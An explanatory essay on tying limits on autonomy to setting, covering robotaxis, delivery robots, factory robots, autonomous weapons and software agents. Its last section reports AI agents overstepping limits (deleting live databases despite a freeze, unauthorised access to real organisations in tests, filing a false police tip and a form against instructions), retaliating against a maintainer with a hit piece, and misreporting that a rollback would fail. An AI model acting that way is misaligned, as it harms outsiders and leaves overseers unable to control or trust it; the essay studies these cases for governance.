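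Crash rates do not include dangerous driving that does not end in a collision. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta recorded six.

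In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined and relied on a software update, which became a formal recall that December. On 9 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026.

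The cars were on streets within their domain when they passed the buses, often in ordinary residential areas. A map of where people live would not have shown the danger, because it lasts only a minute or so wherever a bus stops. The district's proposed limit on hours would have stopped the service at those times, but also for much of the morning and afternoon.

Emergency scenes are also brief and hard to map in advance. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 incidents that year of driverless cars getting in its way, such as by stopping in front of fire engines or driving into areas that crews had closed off. California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials draw a temporary zone and send it to the companies electronically. Within two minutes of receiving it, a company must direct its cars to leave the zone, and no others may enter. Companies must also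 answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the car and move it by hand. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

Such a zone lets a fire crew quickly add, within minutes, a restriction that no manufacturer could have put in its permit application. But it works only on cars that can still drive. A car that has stopped because its software cannot interpret the scene may not be able to leave by itself.

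The same rules let police send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Officers have no driver to ticket in these cars, and California previously had no formal process for notifying the company of a violation.

### How a car leaves its domain

Under guidance from the University of York, an automated car must drive safely while its approved conditions hold, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. It can do this by handing over to a human driver or by reaching a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe.

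The car can easily detect some of these limits. It can compare its position with a map and its speed with the permitted maximum, and its diagnostics can reveal a failed sensor. Bad weather is harder to detect, because the software has to infer from a blurred image or scattered laser pulses that it can no longer see far enough. Situations that the designers did not foresee are the hardest, because the car has no condition to check them against. Other people can also force a car out of its domain. For example, police may divert a driverless truck from a motorway onto a road it is not approved for, and California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) anticipates that the truck may then have to stop.

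Many robotaxis can also request help from a person in a control centre. A remote assistant answers questions or suggests a route while the software keeps driving, but a remote driver takes over the steering and brakes. California requires a special permit for remote drivers and an ordinary driving licence for remote assistants, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

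This arrangement failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of the city, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some of them first asked remote staff to confirm that the lights were out. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but that a surge of these requests caused delays. Stationary cars blocked streets that were already jammed, and Waymo suspended the service.

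The trouble came from hundreds of cars following a cautious procedure at the same time. If a fleet of 800 cars normally makes one request per car per hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, seven people can just keep up. If a blackout raises this to ten requests per car per hour, the company needs 67 people. A safety analysis of one car at a time would not reveal this problem. Companies applying to run a driverless service in California must now report how often their cars became immobilized in the previous 12 months.

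### When the fallback did the harm

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and came to a stop. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

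Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that its software had classified the crash as a side collision, for which the programmed fallback was to pull over out of traffic. A camera had recorded the woman's legs, but the software was not tracking her as a person. A human driver who had just run somebody over would probably have got out to look.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the department said the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. It later admitted giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

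Staying still is safer when someone may be under the car, but not when the car is on a railway crossing or blocking an ambulance. No single fallback suits every situation, so a car still needs information about its surroundings after it aborts its trip.

California's regulators shut down Cruise's whole driverless operation, which was a blunt response to a fault in one manoeuvre. Under the 2026 rules, they can instead limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. For example, they could keep a fleet off fast roads until the company has corrected a fault that matters only at high speed. Such limits on autonomy are graded and depend on a company's record as well as on the place.

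### Delivery robots on pavements

Pavement robots rarely move with enough energy to kill anyone, so lawmakers have mostly limited their weight and speed. The limits vary greatly. In 2017 Virginia allowed robots weighing up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms) without cargo to travel at up to 10 miles per hour. In 2020 Pennsylvania allowed robots weighing up to 550 pounds (250 kilograms) without cargo to travel at up to 12 miles per hour on pavements. An unloaded robot at the Pennsylvanian limits has about 16 times as much kinetic energy as one at the original Virginian limits.

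In December 2017 San Francisco also limited where delivery robots could operate, allowing only tests on wide pavements in industrial districts, at no more than 3 miles per hour and with a person within 30 feet. Driverless cars, which can do far more damage, later gained access to nearly the whole city. The city regulated pavements while the state regulated cars, so the difference reflects who was in charge more than any comparison of the risks.

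These robots, too, can cause harm by stopping. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a student who uses a wheelchair said a delivery robot had stopped at a kerb ramp and left her stuck in the road as the lights changed. The university paused the robots' trial. A stationary robot is a minor nuisance to most pedestrians, but counting the people nearby does not show whether one of them needs the ramp.

### Robots that slow down as people approach

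Manufacturers traditionally fenced industrial robot arms off from people, which limited where the robots could operate. Speed and separation monitoring can replace the fence. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot must slow down or stop early enough that nobody can reach it while it is moving. ISO, the international standards body, published a formula for this in its 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 and added the method to its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 2025.

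The formula gives the minimum distance between the robot and a person:

Minimum distance = person's movement + robot's movement before braking + robot's braking distance + intrusion distance + uncertainty about the person's position + uncertainty about the robot's position

If the system does not measure the person's speed, it treats them as walking straight towards the robot at a brisk 1.6 metres per second. The person keeps walking while the system reacts and the robot brakes. The intrusion distance allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

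Suppose the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds of braking to stop from 1 metre per second. At half that speed, with the same braking force, it needs 0.15 seconds. The remaining figures are also invented.

| Distance in metres | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person's movement | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 | 0.05 |
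| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Intrusion distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Minimum distance | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The robot can work at full speed until someone comes within 1.2 metres, then at half speed until the person is 0.8 metres away. More than half of the 1.2 metres allows for the person's own movement before the robot stops, so a faster sensor or better brakes can shorten the distance considerably.

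This limit depends on how close the nearest person is, not on how many people are in the building. One technician who walks up to the robot at night will slow it, even though fifty workers standing ten metres away would not. Crowding still matters indirectly, without anybody having to declare the area crowded or empty, because it makes someone more likely to be near the robot. If people were scattered at random with one for every two square metres of floor, somebody would be within 1.2 metres of the robot about 90 per cent of the time, and it would rarely reach full speed.

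The method needs sensors that reliably detect everyone who might approach, which is much easier in a factory than on a street. It also becomes impractical at higher speeds. For a car at 25 miles per hour that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes hard, the same formula gives about 14 metres before any allowance for uncertainty. A car that had to slow down whenever a pedestrian was that close could barely move through a city centre, so driverless cars have to predict which people on the pavement will step into the road.

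## Is the number of people nearby a sound basis for limiting autonomy?

European drone rules become stricter as the number of people below rises, while a factory robot slows down for even one person in an otherwise empty building. The drone rules mainly limit total deaths, and the robot's speed limit protects each individual. A limit on autonomous weapons could serve either aim, but civilian density is a much better basis for limiting total deaths than for protecting each individual.

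### The case for a limit based on density

An error usually hurts more people where more people are nearby, and most recorded civilian casualties from explosive weapons occur in populated areas. A commander can set a boundary before launch, and an investigator can later check which side of it a crater is on. The investigator would find it much harder to check whether the commander gave enough weight to civilian lives, because that depends on what the commander knew and thought at the time.

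A rule about places is also harder to argue away than a judgement about each attack. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how consistently people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts and officers understood the rule in the abstract and responded to the relevant facts, but their answers varied widely. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones.

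A density limit would not end this disagreement, because states would still have to choose a number. But they would argue about it before anyone had a particular target in view. Amichai Cohen, who directs the institute's programme on national security, instead concludes from the study that armies should focus on the steps they take before deciding to attack and on investigating the harm afterwards.

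### A simple model of expected harm

The expected harm from mistaken strikes is roughly the product of four terms:

Expected wrongful harm = wrongful triggers per hour × hours of operation × people within reach × severity

A wrongful trigger is a strike on something that is not a lawful target. Severity here means the share of people within reach whom the strike is likely to kill.

Suppose ten civilian trucks an hour drive through the search area and the weapon wrongly strikes 1 per cent of them, or 0.1 an hour. If each strike reaches two people and kills half of them, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths an hour. Suppose instead that the area has ten times as many people and ten times as many trucks. The weapon then makes one wrongful strike an hour, which reaches 20 people, so the expected toll is ten deaths an hour. A tenfold rise in density has increased expected harm a hundredfold, because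 there are more wrongful strikes and more people within reach of each one.

Crowding does not always raise both terms. A system that reacts only to incoming rockets and missiles, such as Trophy, should make few extra mistakes in a city. A munition that can strike only once can make at most one mistake, however many civilian trucks pass.

The model leaves out people who die near a correctly chosen target, and their number tends to rise with density too. It also leaves out who the people are. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, adapts a framework from climate science that covers the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the measures available to reduce the harm. Two streets with the same number of people can differ greatly in vulnerability if the residents of one are too ill or too poor to leave.

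### A crowded area and a quiet one

Suppose a commander can send a weapon capable of repeated strikes to either of two areas. Area A is a busy district where the weapon will encounter 10 military and 100 civilian vehicles during one search. Area B is quiet countryside where it will encounter 20 civilian vehicles and an average of 0.5 military ones. In both areas, it strikes 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly strikes 1 per cent of the civilian ones.

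| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct strikes per search | 9 | 0.45 |
| Wrong strikes per search | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes | 10% | 31% |
| Wrong strikes for every 9 correct ones | 1 | 4 |

A density limit would favour Area B, where each search causes a fifth as many wrong strikes. But nearly a third of the strikes there hit civilian vehicles. To destroy nine military vehicles, the commander would need about 20 searches of places like Area B, and would hit four civilian vehicles instead of one. If military vehicles turn up independently and at random, about 61 per cent of those searches would encounter none, and any strike during them would be a mistake.

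A wrong strike in the busy district would probably hurt more people. If it hurt four times as many as a wrong strike in the countryside, mistakes would cause equal civilian casualties per military vehicle destroyed in both areas. Density therefore matters, but so do the error rate and the ratio of military to civilian vehicles. A rule based only on the number of people nearby would allow the weapon in Area B, where it could lawfully strike almost nothing.

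### Does a lone shepherd get less protection?

A limit on autonomy that loosens as population density falls seems to ignore that a shepherd alone on a hillside has as strong a claim not to be killed by mistake as someone in a city square. Safety engineers address this by limiting individual and collective risk separately. The American rules for commercial rocket launches, in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, cap expected public casualties at one in 10,000 per launch and the risk to any one member of the public at one in a million. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommends the same two figures.

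Each limit rules out risks that the other would allow. With only the collective limit, a launch company could expose one shepherd to a risk of one in 10,000, which is 100 times the individual limit. With only the individual limit, it could expose each of a million city residents to a one-in-a-million risk and expect one casualty per launch. If everyone exposed faces the same risk, the individual limit is stricter for groups of fewer than 100 people, and the collective limit is stricter for larger groups.

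The same reasoning supports extra protection for towns on top of a minimum that applies everywhere. The law of war sets no numerical limit on the risk to one civilian.

A density limit could also move risk from one group of people to another. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) discusses an example by the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which gives 40 expected deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for most people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for one million of them. That policy leaves 11 expected deaths, but those one million people become five times as likely to die as before.

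If armies responded to a density limit by moving autonomous weapons from cities to farmland, farmers could be in the position of those one million people. The limit might reduce total deaths, but the farmers could reasonably object that it had put them in more danger to protect someone else. A limit that kept the weapons out of cities without sending more of them to the countryside would not have this problem.

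### The dignity objection

Some critics object to machines killing people even where no bystander is in danger. A speaker at the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) traced the horror of autonomous weapons to three causes: machines having their own ideas about whom to harm, humans having no role in the decision, and machines having too little information to be accurate. Keeping a weapon away from civilians makes inaccuracy less dangerous, but it does not give humans a role in the decision.

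In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that the rights to life and due process create a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force by itself, and that a human must determine that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Asaro also argues that a principled line prevents a gradual slide towards more autonomy. A density threshold would allow such a slide, because states could keep raising it.

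Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, even when the targets are enemy fighters and even if the weapons obeyed the law and saved lives overall. If so, no level of technical competence could justify using them. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that the weapons' algorithms reduce people to data points.

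The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a separate problem about blame. He argues that if an autonomous weapon bombed soldiers who were clearly trying to surrender, nobody could fairly be held responsible, because the designers and the commander did not control the weapon's choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Simpson and Müller respond by comparing the weapon to a child soldier. Adults who arm children and send them into battle are responsible for the killings that follow, even though the children make some choices themselves. In the same way, they argue, commanders and politicians would be responsible for killings by weapons they should not have deployed.

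Simpson and Müller accept that nobody might be to blame when a weapon that meets a morally acceptable standard of reliability kills a civilian. They compare this to an engineer who builds a bridge to a reasonable standard and is not to blame if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it.

This is a good answer to the problem of blame, but it does not answer Asaro or Heyns. A better reply is that a soldier who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates may not know who will die there either. If a human must consider every person killed, many accepted weapons fail that test too. Defenders of the dignity objection can respond that respect depends partly on what an act expresses. Armies forbid soldiers to mutilate enemy corpses, although the dead cannot suffer, because mutilation shows contempt for them. If sending a machine to kill someone also shows contempt, making the machine more accurate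 does not remove the objection.

The argument from dignity is unsettled. Sharkey (2018) notes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that dignity is only one of several reasons campaigners give for a ban, and that other scholars have criticised relying on it. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether these weapons could meet a basic standard of respect, and under what conditions.

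If the objection is right, it supports banning autonomous attacks on people however few civilians are nearby. It is a weak argument against a system that shoots down unmanned rockets, even in a city. Crewed tanks and ships are harder cases, and for them the surroundings may matter. The ICRC's *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems* suggests that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and might also limit those that target objects, depending on the danger to human life. The ICRC (2021) also quotes Boulanin and colleagues' finding that ethical concerns appear greater where civilians are at risk.

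### Could precise machines save lives in cities?

Arkin (2015), a roboticist, worries that banning autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths. He argues that future machines could behave better than soldiers because they would not need to protect themselves, could hold fire when a target is uncertain, and would not become angry. They could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person could.

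Soldiers make many errors. CNA (2018) found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one area with daily attacks on coalition troops, girls cutting grass with sickles were mistaken for armed men. A machine that avoided such errors might save the most lives in crowded places, where a density limit would forbid it. Waymo's safety record in San Francisco shows that self-driving cars can be safer than human drivers in a crowded city.

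The evidence for weapons is much weaker than for cars. Arkin was writing about what weapons might do after years of research, and supported a moratorium in the meantime. Even after that research, he recommended using them in high-intensity wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, so that they would encounter fewer civilians. But he also suggested using them to clear rooms and counter snipers, which armies often have to do in towns. Designers might anticipate the moral problems of such narrow missions, so Arkin's limits depend on the task as well as the place.

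Even a machine with a lower error rate could kill more civilians if it made attacks easier and therefore more frequent. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and 10 per cent hit the wrong target, while autonomous weapons carry out 300 and 5 per cent do. The autonomous weapons have half the error rate but hit 15 wrong targets instead of 10.

Heyns's report to the UN Human Rights Council puts the burden of proof on those who want to use autonomous weapons, who must justify specific uses in particular circumstances. A density limit could apply this by forbidding autonomous strikes in towns until an army has shown that they would reduce civilian harm. The army could collect some of the evidence by running the software alongside human crews without letting it fire. If the software chose 300 targets and independent reviewers found no mistakes, the army could be about 95 per cent confident that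 the software's error rate was below 1 per cent in similar conditions. That rate might not hold in actual use, because an enemy who knew that software was choosing targets might behave differently.

### Would fighters move into towns?

A density limit gives fighters a reason to hide among civilians, where autonomous weapons are not allowed to attack them. Using civilians as shields is illegal, but fighters who ignore that law would still benefit from the limit. Their presence could then expose residents to attacks by human-controlled weapons.

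An army could still attack a town with a piloted drone or a guided bomb, so the limit would not make the town a complete refuge. Fighters already have reasons to hide in towns, since the proportionality rule forbids some attacks there. The limit might therefore add little incentive to do so when piloted weapons work well.

The density limit could have a much larger effect when the defender can jam piloted drones, because it forbids drones from choosing targets themselves in populated areas. A unit with a good jammer in the middle of a town could then be safe from both piloted and autonomous drones. The attacker might give up, or might shell the unit's position and kill more civilians than a drone would have, in which case the limit could make the town more dangerous.

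Statman argues, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, that an army's moral duty does not weaken when the other side commits murder. This is a good reason to keep protecting residents when fighters move in, but it does not show that a density limit is the best way to do so. If the limit prevents 10 wrongful deaths but attracts fighters whose presence leads to 12 additional deaths, it has failed to protect people. Keeping the exact boundaries secret makes them harder to exploit, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check that an army obeys them.

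### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Any density threshold is partly arbitrary, including the step at 500 people per square kilometre in the European drone rules. Speed limits are partly arbitrary too, but they save lives because drivers and police know the exact limit. An arbitrary threshold can be better than a vague one if most places above it differ from most places below it in the risk the rule is meant to limit.

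Poorly chosen thresholds can still do damage. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate their approach with a table that rates risk by the severity and likelihood of harm. It rates a 19 per cent likelihood of "serious" harm as a negligible risk, but a 21 per cent likelihood as a high risk. They offer the table only as a starting point, and decline to assign numbers to legal and moral principles partly because the numbers could seem arbitrary. They also warn that developers and operators may lose faith in a system whose ratings depend too much on who makes them.

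One of their remedies is to raise the risk rating when the evidence is weak. If a few tests in good weather suggest that mistaken strikes are unlikely, a regulator could rate the weapon as if such strikes were one step more likely. The same idea would improve a density limit. An area with an estimated 400 people per square kilometre, based on an old census, could be treated as having more than 500 until someone checked again. Commanders would then have a reason to improve their information and would benefit less from not knowing who was there.

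### What else should a rule consider?

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against requiring the same form of human control for every weapon. They contrast a weapon that looks for targets of opportunity in a populated area with one that intercepts incoming rockets, for which milder control may be enough. *Autonomy in weapons systems and its meaningful human control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) proposes that control should depend on the weapon's mission, where it is deployed and how it performs its tasks. The strictest forms would apply unless states agreed otherwise. Civilian density helps describe where a weapon is deployed, but not its mission or how it performs its tasks.

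**Reliability in that setting.** *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* identifies poor reliability in unfamiliar environments as a particular risk of weapons that use AI for targeting. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably in real conditions. Suppose the weapon in the earlier example had a 1 per cent error rate in open country, but smoke and damaged vehicles raised it to 5 per cent in the busy district. Area A would then have five wrong strikes for every nine correct ones. A good record in open country should therefore not be enough to permit a weapon's use in a city.

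Reliability can still justify looser limits when the evidence comes from the relevant setting. The rocket rules allow this for one requirement, that a launch company protect the public against accidents with severe consequences. One way to meet it is to show that the rocket has enough "demonstrated reliability" during the relevant phase of flight.

**Time for a human to intervene.** Under the eCFR rules, a company that relies on aborting a flight must allow for the delay between a rocket breaking a safety limit and the abort system acting. A similar calculation would show whether an operator has time to stop a weapon. If a munition starts its dive 500 metres from the target at 50 metres per second, the operator has ten seconds. That may be enough to recognise a lone tank in a field, but not to check a street full of people. A rule limiting autonomy could require the munition to keep circling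 until the operator has had time to look.

Intervening can also make things worse. The rocket rules require limits that avoid aborting a flight when that would endanger the public more than letting it continue. For the same reason, a munition that self-destructs when it loses its link should not do so above a market.

An error matters less if someone can undo it. If a system wrongly jams a civilian radio, the operator can switch the jammer off, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. A rule could therefore permit some autonomous jamming in towns where it forbids autonomous strikes. Jamming can still cause irreversible harm, for example if an ambulance misses a call and a patient dies.

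Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using autonomous weapons. Civilians on the other side must face less risk of wrongful death than they would from an all-human force, and the risk must be as low as technologically feasible. They compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The villagers now risk the dam collapsing, but they are safer overall if a collapse is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

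An autonomous weapon should be compared with what the army would do without it. The weapon is an improvement if it kills fewer civilians than the shelling it replaces, but it adds a danger if the army would otherwise have left the village alone. Asaro warns that by keeping an army's own soldiers out of danger, such weapons could also make it easier to start wars. In that case, comparing individual strikes would miss the largest effect on civilians.

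A rule combining these conditions could set a minimum standard everywhere and stricter requirements in populated places. The weapon in the earlier example might fail the minimum standard in Area B, because 31 per cent of its strikes there would be wrong. If the commander replaced it with a weapon that recognised the same military vehicles but wrongly struck only one civilian vehicle in 1,000, the share of wrong strikes would fall to about 4 per cent in Area B and 1 per cent in Area A. That might be good enough for an autonomous search of the countryside. In the busy district, a human would still have to approve each strike unless the army could show that requiring approval would endanger more civilians.

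## What counts as a populated place for a software agent?

For the purpose of limiting autonomy, a software agent is in a populated place when its access lets it affect people who have not agreed to deal with it. Access here means the accounts, passwords and network connections that determine what the agent can read or change. Whom the agent might harm depends on this access, not on population density.

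### Possible substitutes for density

The closest substitute for civilian density is the number of third parties that one action can reach. Correcting a private note reaches no third parties, but publishing a faulty update to popular software may break the programs of everyone who installs it. An action that reaches many people may still harm only one, as when an agent posts a false accusation on a busy forum, although the harm grows as more people read it.

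Consent also matters. A customer who knowingly opens a chat with a shop's AI support agent has agreed to deal with it, unlike a stranger who receives the same agent's sales email. Someone who gives an AI assistant the passwords to their email and chat accounts consents for themselves but not for their contacts. Some owners of OpenClaw, a free AI assistant, leave its control page open to the internet. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that an attacker who finds such a page could impersonate the owner to their contacts and insert messages into ongoing conversations (Krebs on Security, 2026).

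An agent's permissions limit whom it can reach. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, distinguishes between an organisation's internal systems, external systems, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that cannot affect any other system. It also separates permission to read from permission to write. An agent with read-only access to a customer database cannot delete it, but it could leak the contents if it can also send messages. Permissions are hardest to list for agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard, because they can do almost anything a person could do in the same browser.

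Another measure is whether someone can undo the action. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled after an error, with one that emails people outside the organisation. If a user backs up a file every hour, an agent that ruins the file destroys at most an hour's work. If an agent sends an email that reveals a customer's illness, the company can apologise, but the recipients will still know about the illness.

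A rare error can become frequent when many copies of an agent act at once. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions an hour, makes a harmful error once in 10,000 actions, and affects three people each time. On average, one copy would harm about one person every 56 hours, while 500 copies would harm nine people an hour. Copies also tend to share faults, so hundreds of them may react badly to the same event at the same moment, as driverless cars did when they blocked streets during San Francisco's blackout.

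Permissions are the best basis for the boundary because an administrator can check them before the agent starts. The number of third parties, their consent, the number of copies and the chance of undoing an error can then help determine how strict the limit should be.

### From a test machine to a public forum

These measures separate four common settings:

| Setting | Whom an error can affect | Did they agree to deal with an agent? | Can someone undo the error? |
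|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test machine | Nobody outside the test | Not applicable | Yes, by resetting the machine |
| A user's own files | The user, and anyone whose details are in the files | The user did | Usually, if there is a backup |
| A company's live systems | Customers, staff and suppliers | Often only to deal with the company | Sometimes |
| Forums, marketplaces, inboxes and open-source projects | Anyone who reads, trades or uses the code there | Rarely, unless the host admits agents | Often only in part |

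The table resembles the population bands in the European drone rules, but an agent can move between rows much faster than a drone can fly from farmland to a town. With the right password, it can go from editing a private draft to publishing it in less than a second. A buffer zone around the permitted area would give nobody time to react, so the limit has to block the action itself. A driverless car that leaves its operational design domain raises a similar problem, but it can often still stop safely, whereas stopping an agent after it has sent a message is too late.

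The people who run a public setting can also make rules for everyone who enters it. For example, the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, require a human in the loop for new code contributions. Such a rule lets a community refuse to deal with unsupervised agents, but it binds only those who want something from the community.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval, but it still had permission to alter the live data. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, so the known harm was mostly to his own project.

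A limit based on the setting would probably have prevented this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The freeze also limited where the agent could act, but it was only an instruction. IMDA recommends access controls that make it impossible for an agent to use a forbidden tool, rather than a prompt telling it not to.

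A year later, an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data. A rule that lets an agent act freely on test databases fails in this situation if it relies on the agent to recognise them. A separate password for the live database would have protected it despite the agent's mistake.

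The losses can be much larger than one developer's project. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent was unsupervised and had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. It endangered months of other people's work but few outsiders, so a count of third parties would miss the loss unless it included everyone whose work was on the server.

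### An attack from an isolated machine

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to Matplotlib that would make it run faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it. The project required human involvement and had set this task aside to help new programmers learn. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In the post, which 404 Media quotes, the agent complained that Shambaugh had decided AI agents "aren’t welcome contributors".

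The agent ran on OpenClaw, inside a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This setup protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish on the open internet. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called it a social experiment, according to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

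The agent harmed one person's reputation. Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments they had seen took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that it later admitted AI had fabricated. It withdrew the article, but by then false material from two AI systems was circulating.

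Nobody has established whether a human told the agent to write the post. Shambaugh analysed the agent's activity records, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, and found that it published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. That pattern suggests that software was running the account at the time, but a human could have told it earlier to retaliate against critics. 404 Media notes that humans had been behind much of the supposed agent behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

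A rule requiring human approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person would have stopped an attack that the agent wrote by itself, but not one that its operator wanted published. Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out of the project, but the maintainers could not control what the agent posted elsewhere.

### Tests that reached real organisations

An agent on a test machine can still reach real people if the machine has internet access. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test 122 times to see how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, according to Cyber Daily. AISI disclosed that in 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions and contained the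 incident within about an hour of discovering it. All the attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem in its own tests. It told Claude the setting was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the internet available. Anthropic found that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. It later reported a fourth after searching transcripts it had missed.

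Anthropic's mistake resembles that of an army that assumes an evacuated district is empty. The test would have harmed nobody if the machine had been isolated as described, and a good rule for isolated machines would have permitted it. The rule must therefore require someone to confirm the isolation, for example by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before the agent starts. If a test needs the internet, as the British one may have, its designers could let the agents contact only a short list of addresses.

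Software agents can affect many outsiders. By 26 September 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). This figure is a better measure of exposure than of damage, because a notification does not show how badly an organisation was hurt.

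An agent can do serious harm even when its action reaches only one outsider. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and had submitted a federal form against instructions. A false tip reaches one police department and might name one innocent person. A limit based only on the number of people reached would treat it like a private email, although the police can respond to a tip by searching a home or arresting someone. Contact with the police, courts and similar authorities therefore needs its own strict limit, however few people an action reaches.

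### How published schemes grade an agent's freedom

Singapore launched its governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework separates an agent's autonomy from the range of actions it can take. A coding agent might choose its own steps but have permission only to read files, or it might have access to the whole web but need approval for every action.

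IMDA lists factors that make an agent's errors more harmful, including access to sensitive data, access to external systems, permission to change things and the difficulty of reversing those changes. External access also makes errors more likely, because a web page can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The setting therefore affects both how often an agent goes wrong and how much harm its errors cause, as it does for a weapon on a crowded road. But the list leaves out how many outsiders an agent can affect and whether they agreed to deal with it, so an organisation could follow it closely and still give outsiders too little weight.

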